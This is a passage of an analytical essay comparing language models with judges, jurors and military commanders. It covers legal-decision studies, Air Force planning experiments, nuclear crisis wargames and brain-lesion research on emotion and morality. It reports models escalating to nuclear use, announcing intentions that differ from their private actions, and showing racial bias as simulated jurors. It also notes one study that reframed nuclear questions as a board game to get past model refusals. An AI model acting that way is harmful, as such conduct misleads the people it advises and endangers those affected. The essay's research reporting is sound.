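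The follow-up, "Silicon Formalism", compared GPT-5 with 61 federal judges. In the test case, as described in Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, someone gives a friend a lift and the friend is hurt in an accident. The question was which jurisdiction's law applied. Posner and Saran varied how sympathetic the parties were, where the accident happened, and whether the governing law was a rule or a standard. A rule makes the answer depend on a definite fact, such as the place of the accident, while a standard requires weighing several considerations. GPT-5 gave the legally correct answer every time. The judges were inconsistent and made some factual and legal errors. They followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, though the difference was not statistically significant.

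Even a standard can have a clear answer when the facts are one-sided enough, and GPT-5's result is impressive for problems of that kind. It is weaker evidence of how GPT-5 would handle questions that Moor would call fuzzy, such as whether a defendant used reasonable force. The judges may also have taken less care over a hypothetical accident than they would over a real one.

### Fidelity to law or a missing capacity

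In his lecture, Posner treated the models' formalism as a possible weakness. He said that law students are formalists too and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The argument assumes that experience teaches judges when to depart from the rules, but experience may also teach them that they can do so without consequences. The first experiment measured whether the judges responded to the defendant's character, but not whether they were right to do so.

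It is hard to see why sympathy for the defendant should have affected that appeal. Whether the lower court misread the precedent does not depend on how likeable the defendant was. If two people had committed the same acts and only the more charming one won his appeal, the other would have good reason to complain. Sympathy is easier to justify in a juror. Jurors who nullify an unjust law are responding to something the written law leaves out, and a juror who could never do so would lack part of what people have valued in juries. Indifference to sympathy could therefore be a virtue in an appeal judge and a defect in a juror.

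Katz and Zamir (2026), in *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, offer better evidence on whether the models lack a capacity or just follow a default. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges. The people balanced law and justice. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by justice.

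So these models could act on considerations of justice despite their formalism, but they did not decide for themselves how much weight to give law and justice in the case at hand. This is close to the difference between calculation and judgment, and is probably the clearest experimental sign of that difference so far. A defender of the models could reply that they followed their instructions, and that people who agree to apply the law and then let fairness influence them are not obviously doing better. Katz and Zamir found that the models became somewhat less rigid when asked to consider sympathy or to predict what judges would do, but Posner and Saran had no success with similar prompts. Developers have since released several generations of models, which may balance law and justice differently.

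### Simulated jurors

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappala and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with human mock jurors. It repeated a 2023 experiment in which Fraser and colleagues gave people an eight-page transcript of a fictional sexual assault trial. The transcript had 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race (Black or White) and job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five), and the delay between the alleged assault and the report (5, 20 or 35 years). Sun and colleagues ran each version 32 times on each of three models (GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet), which produced 2,304 responses. Each response gave a probability of guilt from 0 to 100 and a verdict.

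The models gave slightly higher probabilities of guilt than people had, averaging about 64 compared with 59, but they convicted in only 21% of responses, compared with 49% for people. The models apparently had a higher threshold for convicting. If the ratings follow a bell curve and everyone in a group convicts above the same cut-off, that cut-off is about 74 for the models and 60 for people. In the threshold formula, these correspond to a k of roughly 2.8 and 1.5, both far below Blackstone's 10. This estimate is crude, and the probability a model gives may have little to do with how it reached its verdict.

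The models' ratings also varied less, with a standard deviation of about 12 points (under 3 for Claude), compared with 22 to 32 among people. Sun and colleagues suggest that this consistency could make legal decisions more stable. However, 768 responses from one model are more like one juror answering 768 times than like 768 jurors. A unanimous verdict carries weight partly because it is hard to convince twelve different people. Twelve copies of Claude would agree much more easily, so their agreement would mean less. Any blind spot in the model would also affect every court that used it.

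The defendant's race and occupation affected the models' verdicts, although neither had anything to do with the strength of the evidence. The odds of conviction were 1.58 times as high for a White defendant as for a Black one, and 1.25 times as high for the dentist as for the landscaper. Fraser's human jurors had also been harsher on White defendants. The direction of this bias may be specific to the crime, since the models associated White defendants more strongly with sexual assault. Sun and colleagues cite an experiment by Hofmann and colleagues in which models were more likely to convict speakers of African American English even though nobody had mentioned race. A test that only changes a racial label could miss this kind of bias, which is a particular concern for a jury that works from transcripts of what people said.

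Having five accusers instead of one had the largest effect, multiplying the odds of conviction by about 18. Sun and colleagues call this a logical fallacy that the models share with people, but it is not necessarily one. Similar accusations made independently by five people are normally evidence, and courts restrict such evidence because jurors may give it too much weight, not because it has none. The experiment does not show how much weight would be right, so it cannot show that the models gave too much. The models also convicted more readily when the alleged crime was reported after 5 years rather than 35. The length of the delay barely mattered to people, but considering it is not necessarily a mistake either, because memories fade.

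Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested whether 20 mostly newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, respond to an emotional statement from the defendant. GPT-5.4 wrote profiles of twelve jurors, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and 500 contestable criminal cases, which a practising lawyer reviewed. Each model played these jurors with and without the statement, for 432,000 decisions in total. Wu scored the severity of each verdict from 0 for "not guilty" to 15 for the most serious charge.

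For most models, the defendant's statement left 70% to 80% of verdicts unchanged. It made 15 of the 20 models harsher on average, though no model's average moved by more than 0.6 points. Some simulated jurors treated an apology as an admission, but a Gemini 3 Flash juror acquitted a woman of concealing a murder weapon after she explained that she had feared retaliation against her family. A match between the defendant's background and the juror's mattered more than how emotional or remorseful the statement was. One GPT-5 Mini juror, for example, began its reasons with "As a mother I feel deep compassion".

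Wu thinks these results resemble findings about human juries, where jurors can be more lenient towards people like themselves. But Wu's prompts assigned each model a character, so a model that convicts more often when playing a conservative juror may be reproducing what its training texts suggest about conservatives. That could help a lawyer rehearse a closing speech, which is the use Wu has in mind. The results are weak evidence of how a model would decide without an assigned character, and the simulated jurors never deliberated together. Still, they show that sympathy can sway a language model's verdict when the prompt makes it a juror with a life story, so language models are not always as indifferent as GPT-4o was in the war crimes appeal.

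### Agreement, consistency and correctness

An AI system can give consistent answers that are wrong. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes an experiment in which five AI systems made 158,388 decisions about whether someone should break a contract for a more profitable deal if the other party could be fully compensated. In one baseline condition, GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract every time, while Claude Opus 4.1 recommended it only 3.9% of the time. Both were highly consistent, but at most one can have been following the right policy. A court that bought one of these systems would in effect be choosing a theory of contract, perhaps without knowing it.

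A model that answers consistently when the wording is identical may still change its answer when the question is reworded. *LLMs in Court* reports that minor changes to a prompt materially affected the legal conclusions of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and LLaMA models on standard legal test sets. This matters in a trial because the lawyers on each side are paid to find the most favorable wording. People are sensitive to wording too, but a lawyer could easily try a thousand phrasings on a publicly available model before the trial, and could not do that with the actual jurors.

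Agreement with human decision-makers is another common benchmark. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), a study of sentencing, measured how far each model's sentences were from the judges' average, though it acknowledges that nobody knows the correct sentence. All the models were closer to the average than the judges were. The study concludes that the models are therefore closer to any plausible correct sentence, but this is true only in a special case.

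A model can beat the judges on the study's benchmark, which measures distance from their average sentence, and still be further than they are from the correct sentence. If three judges impose 2, 4 and 6 years for the same offence, their average is 4 years, and they are on average 1.3 years away from it. A model that gives 4 years can never be further from the correct sentence than the judges are on average. A model that gives 3 years also beats the judges on the benchmark, since it is only 1 year from their average, but if the correct sentence is 6 years, the model is off by 3 years and the judges by an average of 2. If all the judges are too harsh on some group of defendants, a model close to their average will be too harsh as well.

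Factual accuracy is easier to test than these studies suggest. Researchers could film a staged theft, or an innocent mix-up that looks like one, and have bystanders testify about it to both human juries and models. Because the researchers would know who was guilty, they could count wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals separately. The UNC trial, the sexual assault transcripts and Wu's cases do not allow this because they are fictional, and there is no fact about guilt beyond what the author wrote.

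Staging would not settle whether conduct was dishonest or force was unreasonable. For such questions, some researchers have tried something close to Moor's proposal of assessing the reasons. In *Chinese Court Simulation with LLM-Based Agent System*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) had AI agents act out trials under Chinese procedure. Human experts rated the agents' contributions above those of the real judges and lawyers in many scenarios. But according to the University of Chicago Law School, Posner warned in his lecture that the reasons a model gives may not be what produced its decision. He accepted that human judges' published reasons also differ from their real ones. A good written justification is therefore stronger evidence that the decision can be defended than that the judge, human or artificial, will decide the next case well.

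## Tests of AI systems in military command tasks

The US Air Force has made the most direct comparisons of AI systems with military staff. In 2025 it began a series of experiments in Las Vegas called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming). Software teams get about two weeks to build a planning tool. Battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation, then use it in a simulated fight.

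The Air Force psychologist Elizabeth Frost says in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools* that average decision time fell sevenfold in the first experiment, in June 2025. Executive Gov (2025) reports that the battle managers worked through one scenario with their existing tools and then a similar one with the prototypes. The first scenario gave them practice, which may explain part of the speedup.

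In the second experiment, human staff and AI tools planned strikes on a set of targets with given aircraft and weapons. The staff wrote three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). Some of the AI plans would not have worked. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* describes one error, a proposal to use infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. A tired officer could easily miss such an error.

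### What the 97% measured

The best-known figures come from the third experiment, in September 2025. *Human-Machine Teaming in Battle Management*, published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, is the Air Force's own account. Seven software teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators on "courses of action", sequences of steps meant to achieve the commander's aim. The problems included long-range strikes, electronic warfare and moving aircraft to a new base. The AI tools produced recommendations up to 90% faster than traditional methods, and 97% of the best tool's plans were "viable and tactically valid". People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their options met that standard.

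This compares the best AI tool with human teams in general. The Air Force gives no scores for the other tools or for the best human team, so the gap between a typical tool and a typical team could be much smaller. It also does not define "viable", name the scorers, or say whether they knew which plans came from machines. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) adds only that the Air Force did the evaluation.

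Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, gave Breaking Defense several reasons for caution. The organisers had deliberately put the operators under stress and given them an hour for problems outside their normal training. One participant, an enlisted airman with two years' training, had no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing documents, including spreadsheets of missile and jammer statistics, and many of the people forgot or misremembered what they had read. The company with the winning tool had cleaned up the data and translated the written guidance for its software. Some of the gap therefore came from memory and preparation. But real staffs also work under pressure with too much to read, so a tool that reliably retrieves details such as a missile's range would be useful to them.

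The experiment also may not show whether the tools had stopped making the previous round's mistakes. The simulation could not fully represent weather, so staff entered its effects by hand as airfield closures or delays. The experiment may therefore never have tested whether a tool would again choose an infrared weapon in cloudy weather.

Ohlund said the tools took into account risk, fuel, time, the mix of forces, and routes. The commander's aims were in the briefing, so the tools' task was mostly calculation. Nothing in the published accounts suggests that anyone asked a tool whether the goal was worth the expected civilian deaths. Creating courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for developing an executable plan. Ohlund also said none of the tools was ready for operational use.

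In the May 2026 follow-up, linked tools identified and categorised what was out there, matched it with available forces, and then generated courses of action, Ohlund explains in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*. One captain said his team could complete five or six taskings in the time that one had taken before. The data analysis was still under way, and Ohlund gave no validity figure. After a later DASH, Ohlund said the programme was moving to ambiguous problems with "no perfect answer", Henley reports in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*. Such problems are closer to what commanders face, but a figure like 97% will be harder to interpret when experts disagree about which plans should pass.

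### Language models in simulated crises

Other researchers have tested whether AI systems choose to escalate, which is closer to a commander's moral decision. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) summarises two such studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues put language models in charge of invented nations. Most of the models escalated suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts and that the models' answers shifted with the scenario. Developers have since replaced those models, but the comparison with experts is still valuable because most later studies lack one.

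*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes 21 much longer games in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met six times, and each model also played itself once. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention, then privately chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at once. Each model could choose from 30 actions, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the simulation replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one, and the opponent could not tell that this was an accident.

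At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war was rarer. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser nuclear action. Nuclear threats and strikes seldom made an opponent back down. The other side de-escalated after only a quarter of 268 nuclear-level actions. No model chose any of the eight options for conceding or surrendering, even when losing badly.

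Payne finds this last result "somewhat alarming", but the rules of the game explain part of it. The side that acted more forcefully gained territory in proportion to the difference in force, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. A model that made a concession would therefore normally lose territory. Real leaders can also gain from concessions, as when both sides in a crisis would rather withdraw, and a fairer test would allow for this.

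The game also gave the models characters to play, and described one of the two leaders as unpredictable and dramatic. When Gemini wrote that its reputation for unpredictability was "a tool", it was partly repeating its brief. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its distinctive style. The brief is therefore unlikely to explain the differences between the models, but it could still have made all of them more aggressive.

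The sharpest change in behaviour came with deadlines. In games with no stated time limit, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games against the other models. When the scenario set a final turn, it won six of eight, and its median peak action rose from nuclear posturing to a level beyond an explicit threat of strategic nuclear attack. The number of games is small, and those with deadlines also had different storylines, so Payne cannot fully separate the effects of deadline and storyline. The deadline was a fixed final turn after which defeat was permanent. It did not give the models less time to think, so the result concerns the prospect of permanent defeat more than pressure to decide quickly.

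Near the end of one game, GPT-5.2 chose several nuclear strikes and described them as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater", which sounds like an officer applying the principle of distinction. An accident then turned the strikes into all-out war. Payne interprets such language as a sign that training had left the model with real constraints. The model consistently stopped short of choosing the highest level of escalation, which supports his interpretation. But official documents about nuclear targeting use similar language, and the model could have learned it from them.

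### Changing the model or the question

Jensen and colleagues tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by international relations experts, half of them about escalation. They varied which country the model was advising, and sometimes added sentences that said the state's survival was at risk and mentioned a nuclear strike. Each model answered every version five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model chose between doing nothing, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear weapons.

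The share of answers that threatened or used nuclear weapons ranged from 8% for ERNIE, from the Chinese company Baidu, to 23% for GLM, another Chinese model. The models rarely chose to actually use the weapons. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but was also the most likely to choose no escalation, at 58%. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Jensen and colleagues point out that treating countries differently may be strategically appropriate, and their design cannot show whether it was.

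All five answers to the same escalation prompt agreed only 43% of the time. Some disagreement was inevitable, because the researchers shuffled the order of the options between runs and used a setting that makes a model's answers vary. A staff officer could ask many times and take the most common answer, but one who asks once would not know whether the advice was typical of the model. Nobody asked human experts the same question five times, so it is unclear whether their answers would be more consistent.

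*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) used a much simpler situation. A model advises Alpha, which has nuclear weapons, in the last round of a contest with Beta, which has none and cannot retaliate. Alpha always wins if it launches. In one version Alpha will lose unless it launches, in another the sides are level, and in a third Alpha is certain to win even without launching. Touchent ran each version 30 times per language on nine models. He presented the task as a board game because several models refused to answer direct questions about nuclear use.

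Four of the models launched almost every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched less often, and its launch rate depended heavily on the language of the prompt. With the sides level, it launched in 93% of runs in English and 17% in Japanese. With Alpha already winning, it launched in 40% of runs in English and none in Japanese. Touchent then repeated the winning scenario in English, this time telling the model which language to reason in. It launched in 93% of runs when told to reason in English and 37% when told to reason in Japanese. Instructing the model to write out its analysis in English therefore raised the launch rate from 40% to 93% in the same scenario.

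GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and a single description of its character would not fit the results:

| Test | Situation | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Crisis over many turns, armed opponent | 17% of games |
| Payne, deadline | The same, with a final turn | Every game |
| Touchent | One move, helpless opponent, launching wins | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Advice on a written scenario, five options | At most 1.9% of answers |

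The rows measure different things, since a long game offers many chances to use a weapon and a single question offers one. Still, GPT-5.2 would seem cautious to someone who had read only the first row and reckless to someone who had read only the third. Neither the claim that language models are hawkish nor the claim that a given model is safe holds across the tests. The choice depends heavily on the model and how it is prompted. In the escalation scenarios, Jensen and colleagues found statistically significant differences between 27 of the 28 possible pairs of models. Human decisions also depend on framing, but headquarters that used the same model would all be sensitive to the same changes in framing, as would courts that used the same model.

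### Becoming a commander by degrees

None of these studies proposes letting a language model launch nuclear weapons. According to Jensen and colleagues, seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use them. James Johnson, a scholar of AI and nuclear strategy, worries that as armed forces automate more of the cycle in which they observe, interpret, decide and act, AI systems become strategic actors without anyone choosing to make them so. He calls this the "AI commander" problem.

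The Air Force's chain of tools shows how this could happen. Suppose one tool classifies the men around the ammunition store as fighters, another finds that two bombers are available, and a third offers the commander three plans, all of them air strikes. The commander chooses one, so formally this is decision support. But the tools have a good deal of influence over the decision, because the options don't include waiting a day to see who the men are, and any error in the classification affects all three plans. Ohlund compares the output to a "menu" that staff will present to the right commander.

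Human staffs also narrow the options that commanders consider, but Johnson worries that when an AI system does this, nobody may know what policy it follows. If a ministry replaces one language model with a cheaper one, the results from Jensen and colleagues suggest that the advice in a crisis could become noticeably more or less warlike. Procurement officials would then have made a strategic choice without realising it. To avoid the drift Johnson describes, officials could test for such differences before buying, and commanders could insist that some of the options come from people who have not seen the machine's list.

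Johnson also argued in his 2023 book *AI and the Bomb*, as Payne summarises it, that shorter decision times and opaque machine reasoning could undermine the careful signalling that keeps nuclear rivals from misreading each other. In the Cuban missile crisis, leaders had days to work out what the other side intended. If both sides respond within a minute, a mistaken strike may draw a reply before anyone can explain the mistake.

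### The argument from speed

The opposing view is that armed forces will have to delegate. The side that decides faster can strike first and make the enemy's plans obsolete. People are the slowest part of the process, so a force that waits for them will lose to one that does not. Each side may therefore delegate for fear that the other will do it first, even if both would prefer that humans decide. The Air Force already accepts the premise about speed. Henley (2026) writes in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint* that the US forces "must make decisions faster than any adversary".

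The strength of this argument depends on how much of the total time human decisions take. If planning the strike on the ammunition store takes 19 minutes and the flight takes an hour, cutting the planning to one minute shortens the whole operation by only 23%. That would rarely justify removing the commander. The argument is much stronger for defence against an incoming missile, where the whole engagement may last seconds.

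Checking also takes time. If an officer spent two minutes on each of the ten plans from the second DASH experiment, checking them would take 20 minutes, longer than the 16 minutes in which the human staff wrote three. Checking only the top two would take four minutes, but then the software would have chosen which two the officer saw. As the machines get faster, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay, and the temptation to stop checking grows. This connects the argument from speed to Johnson's worry, because competition pushes officers to skip checks, and as they skip more of them, they gradually delegate decisions to the software.

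Some strategists think delegation could make nuclear threats more credible. Payne cites experimental work by Schwartz and Horowitz suggesting that automated systems may do this by reducing human control. However, removing human control entirely would also leave nobody able to call off an attack after a false alarm.

The argument from speed is about what armies will do, and it does not show that machines would decide well. A general could accept the whole argument and still conclude that rival states need an agreement to slow down. The need for fast action also does not always require the machine to settle the moral question. Commanders can often decide beforehand what a system may attack, where and for how long, although unforeseen circumstances tend to arise in a village full of civilians.

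### Stakes, subordinates and enemies

Nobody could have died in these tests. Payne's models led imaginary countries, and Touchent told his models that they were advising in an "academic game theory simulation" and left civilians out of the prompt. A model's decision to launch in such a game is weak evidence that it would recommend launching in a real war. A model that is careful in a test because it recognises the test might also be less careful elsewhere. Human wargames have the same weakness, so this weakness does not by itself favour officers over machines.

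The tests also leave out most of the people under a commander. When a model in Payne's game chose a strike, the simulation carried it out, with no pilot who could turn back on seeing an unexpected crowd and no staff officer who could ask whether the order was lawful. The DASH operators worked with the tools, and one of them, Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, called some of the outputs "about 80% solutions" in the Air Force's account. But they were judging plans for a simulated battle, so nobody had to persuade frightened soldiers to carry one out.

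The tests also lacked a real opponent. Beta's moves in Touchent's scenario were fixed in advance, and Payne's models faced only each other or themselves. A real opponent could rehearse on the same model, as a lawyer could before a trial, and look for the announcement or feint that makes it hesitate or overreact. Gemini lost two games after citing GPT-5.2's record of not following through on its threats, so even a machine opponent can benefit from a misleading reputation.

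Human officers could play Payne's crises under the same rules and as the same leaders, against models and against each other. If the officers also used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, the rules would be the most likely explanation. Researchers could then reward successful compromises and see whether the officers and the models changed their behaviour equally. For the more ordinary decision about the ammunition store, they could give both groups the same intelligence, gradually raise the expected number of civilian deaths, and record when and why each group calls off the strike.

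## Whether good moral judgment needs emotion

An officer may call off the strike on the ammunition store because the expected number of deaths exceeds a limit, or because he cannot bear the thought of those deaths. Many people who want to keep machines off juries and out of military command think such an emotional reaction is part of deciding well. They assume that nobody can be a good juror or commander without emotion. Researchers can test this assumption on people before asking about machines.

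The premise that good moral judgment needs emotion combines three claims. Emotion may help people notice what matters morally, it may make them feel the gravity of punishing or killing, and it may restrain them. One of these effects can occur without another. A commander could feel sick about a strike and order it anyway, and a juror could notice every sign of a witness's distress without being troubled by the verdict.

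### Brain injuries

The main evidence on noticing comes from people who lost some of their emotions to a brain injury. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes that helps produce emotional responses. They did well on intelligence tests but made terrible decisions in their own lives. One patient spent nearly half an hour listing reasons for and against two possible dates for his next appointment. When Damasio finally suggested the second date, the man said that was fine. Damasio argued that feelings normally mark some options as good or bad, and that without them a person can go on reasoning indefinitely.

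Koenigs, Young, Damasio and colleagues (2007) tested whether such patients also make unusual moral judgments in *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements*. They gave 50 written scenarios to six of these patients, twelve people with other brain injuries and twelve with no brain injury. The six had normal general intelligence, but they showed very little empathy, embarrassment or guilt in daily life, and their skin did not show the usual response to disturbing pictures.

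In most scenarios the patients answered like everyone else. For example, they all refused to abandon a baby just to avoid the burden of caring for it. They differed in 13 harder cases, such as whether to smother one's baby to save a number of people, where their odds of endorsing the harm were about five times as high as those of either comparison group. Koenigs and colleagues think the patients still knew the rules against harming people and in favour of saving them, but lacked the aversion that usually decides which rule people follow when the two conflict.

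Kahane and Shackel (2008), in *Do abnormal responses show utilitarian bias?*, objected that many of the scenarios did not set the greater good against a duty. They asked five professional philosophers to classify the scenarios, and the philosophers counted only eight of the 13 hard cases as clear conflicts of this kind. When Koenigs and colleagues then reanalysed their data using this classification, the patients still chose the greater good more often, in 71% of cases compared with 51% and 49% in the other groups. The difference seems real, although six patients is a small sample. IEET, a technology think tank, reported that Damasio and his colleagues warned against using these hypothetical answers to predict what people would really do.

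These dilemmas show that emotion changes people's answers, but not that it improves them. A utilitarian, who thinks the right act is the one with the best overall consequences, would say that the patients, not the healthy people, got the hard cases right. A commander also has to accept some deaths to prevent others, and someone who could never do this could not plan most operations.

A later experiment is more useful here because it has a less controversial right answer. *Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex Impairs Judgment of Harmful Intent* (Young, Bechara and colleagues, 2010) described ordinary situations that varied in whether someone meant to cause harm and whether they caused it. In one failed attempt, someone puts sugar in a friend's coffee, thinking it is poison. Nine patients with this damage rated failed attempts, including attempted murder, as much more permissible than the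 comparison groups did. All nine also rated failed attempts as more permissible than accidental harms. The comparison groups rated accidental harms as more permissible, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Criminal law treats attempted murder as one of the gravest crimes, so a juror who thought it was better than an accident would be making a serious mistake. The mistake would be about intention, the subject of most of the questions in Smith's robbery trial. But the patients did rate failed attempts as worse than harmless acts with innocent intentions, so they had noticed the bad intention but given it too little weight. This suggests that the usual claim about noticing is slightly wrong, and that emotion affects how much weight people give to what they have noticed.

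Young and colleagues did not measure the patients' emotions during the task, so the emotional explanation is an inference. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of lesion studies, suggests that the patients also have trouble thinking about anything outside their present experience, such as another person's intentions. If so, difficulty imagining such things may explain part of the deficit.

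Other studies link bodily emotion to moral answers more directly. According to *Practical Implications of Empirically Studying Moral Decision-Making*, healthy people whose skin responds more strongly to a dilemma are less willing to endorse harm for the greater good. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with damage to the hippocampus, a structure important for memory, were more emotionally aroused than healthy people during the dilemmas and more likely to refuse to harm one person to save several. So a brain injury can move people's answers in either direction, and it would be odd to assume that more feeling always means better judgment.

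"Emotion" may also be too broad a word for what Damasio's patients lack. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Patients with ventromedial damage reject unfair offers more often than other people do. Moll and de Oliveira-Souza (2007), in *Response to Greene*, argue that this is evidence against a general blunting of emotion, because the patients seem to have kept their anger or even to have more of it. Koenigs and colleagues agree that the damage reduces compassion and guilt but leaves frustration poorly controlled. A juror with that combination would be worse than one who felt nothing.

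The age of injury seems to matter too. The patients in both experiments were injured as adults, after they had learned what other people consider wrong. *The neurobiology of moral sense* reports that similar damage before age 16 can lead to severe antisocial behaviour and interfere with the development of moral judgment. People may therefore need emotion more for learning morality than for applying what they have learned to an easy case.

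### Psychopathy

People with psychopathy, a personality disorder that involves callousness and a lack of guilt and empathy, provide another test. The psychologist James Blair gave some of them a task designed for children. Even three-year-olds usually say that talking in class is fine if the teacher allows it but that hitting is wrong whatever the teacher says. *Psychopaths and blame* reports that the psychopaths in Blair's small sample failed to draw this distinction. One explanation is that they did not see the victim's suffering as a reason against hitting, separate from the rule.

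However, they mistakenly treated too many rules as moral ones, which prisoners might also do to look reformed. Aharoni and colleagues later tested a larger group of prisoners and found that overall psychopathy scores did not predict worse performance. Only some parts of the scale did, including the one that measures emotional deficits.

Much of the later evidence suggests that psychopathic people know what is wrong but care less about it. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) state their result in the title of their paper, *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. *Rational, emotional, or both?* cites evidence that psychopathic people also find moral conflicts less unpleasant. But one study described in *Beyond Trolleyology* suggests that psychopathy is linked both to different personal standards and to a different understanding of society's standards.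 The study asked some participants whether they found an action acceptable themselves and others whether society would.

*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* suggests that standard dilemmas often reveal no deficit in people with psychopathic traits because someone can answer them by applying abstract principles, without responding to the victim. In the paper's tests, psychopathic traits did affect people's judgments about causing others distress.

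It would be disastrous if a commander knew that a strike was wrong and did not care. The effect of such indifference on a juror is less obvious, because she is not tempted to do anything to Smith herself. The more likely danger is that she would see no reason to spend another afternoon on a doubtful witness. People with very little compassion or guilt can evidently learn moral rules and apply them to clear cases. But these emotions seem to influence how much weight people give to intentions and to other people's distress, and jurors have to weigh both.

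### A juror's unease

Chakravarti is more concerned with the gravity of judging. She thinks that the possibility of inflicting pain on an innocent person is an essential part of judging someone. Jurors imagine being in the defendant's place, and they are connected to the defendant, the victim and everyone else the crime affected. A juror who understands what she is doing should therefore be expected to feel uneasy. Chakravarti regards this unease as part of the task rather than an obstacle to it, because it reminds the juror that she is responsible for the result.

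She supports this with the legal historian James Whitman's account of the origin of "reasonable doubt". In *The Origins of Reasonable Doubt* (2008), Whitman argued that medieval Christians feared for their own souls when they judged others. Convicting an innocent person could be a mortal sin, so anyone in doubt was safer refusing to convict. Many jurors were reluctant even when the facts were fairly clear. By the late eighteenth century, English judges were telling jurors that they could convict unless their doubts were reasonable. Whitman called such rules sources of "moral comfort", and he counted the unanimity requirement among them because it let twelve people share the burden of the verdict.

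This history only partly supports Chakravarti. It shows that courts took jurors' unease seriously for centuries, but on Whitman's account the reasonable doubt rule originally protected jurors more than defendants, and it made convictions easier. Requiring unanimity lets each juror block a conviction, which should make mistakes less likely, but it also spreads the responsibility, so each juror may feel less of the gravity that Chakravarti values. Firing squads sometimes loaded one rifle with a blank to lessen each shooter's sense of responsibility in a similar way. If a single juror would feel the weight of a verdict more, then preferring twelve jurors assumes that something besides this feeling matters.

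Jurors' unease could improve verdicts or merely change them. If dread of convicting an innocent person only makes jurors demand a higher probability of guilt, they will convict fewer innocent people and acquit more guilty ones. That may be a good trade, but a legislature could get the same result by raising the standard of proof. Unease adds something a higher standard cannot if jurors feel it more strongly when the evidence is weak, and if it leads them to re-examine testimony that did not quite fit.

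There is some indirect evidence that unease can make jurors more careful. American courts exclude people from death penalty cases if their objections to executions would prevent them from following the law. In 1984, Cowan, Thompson and Ellsworth compared mock juries made up only of eligible people with juries that also included some people who would have been excluded. Jurors in the mixed groups were more critical of the witnesses and remembered the evidence better. But opponents of the death penalty differ from other people in many ways, including how far they trust the police, and disagreement alone might make a jury more careful. Nobody seems to have measured unease itself and checked whether the more troubled juries got more cases right.

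Chakravarti would probably keep her view even if such a study found no effect. She also recommends keeping some activities free of AI so that people get used to making hard choices and living with the results. That is a reason for citizens to serve on juries even if it doesn't make verdicts more accurate, but the defendant may fairly ask why his trial should be used for the jurors' development. As a claim about outcomes, the claim about gravity is plausible but almost untested.

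### Soldiers who did not shoot

Joanna Wilson, a law lecturer writing on a blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, calls human emotions "an important check on violence" in war. She quotes the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who thinks soldiers should always feel deep inhibitions about attacking non-combatants. The best-known examples of such inhibitions concern enemy soldiers.

George Orwell described not shooting an enemy soldier in "Looking Back on the Spanish War". He was lying in wait near the enemy trenches when a man jumped out and ran along the top in full view, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. He had gone there to shoot fascists, but a man holding up his trousers was "visibly a fellow-creature", and Orwell did not fire. He admitted that he was also a poor shot and was thinking mainly about getting back to his own trench.

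The political philosopher Michael Walzer collected several stories of soldiers who were reluctant to shoot an enemy in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). In the First World War, the Italian officer Emilio Lussu had an Austrian officer in his sights when the man lit a cigarette. Lussu could not bring himself to kill someone who was alone and unaware of him, and the corporal beside him would not do it either. Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath and disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the German.

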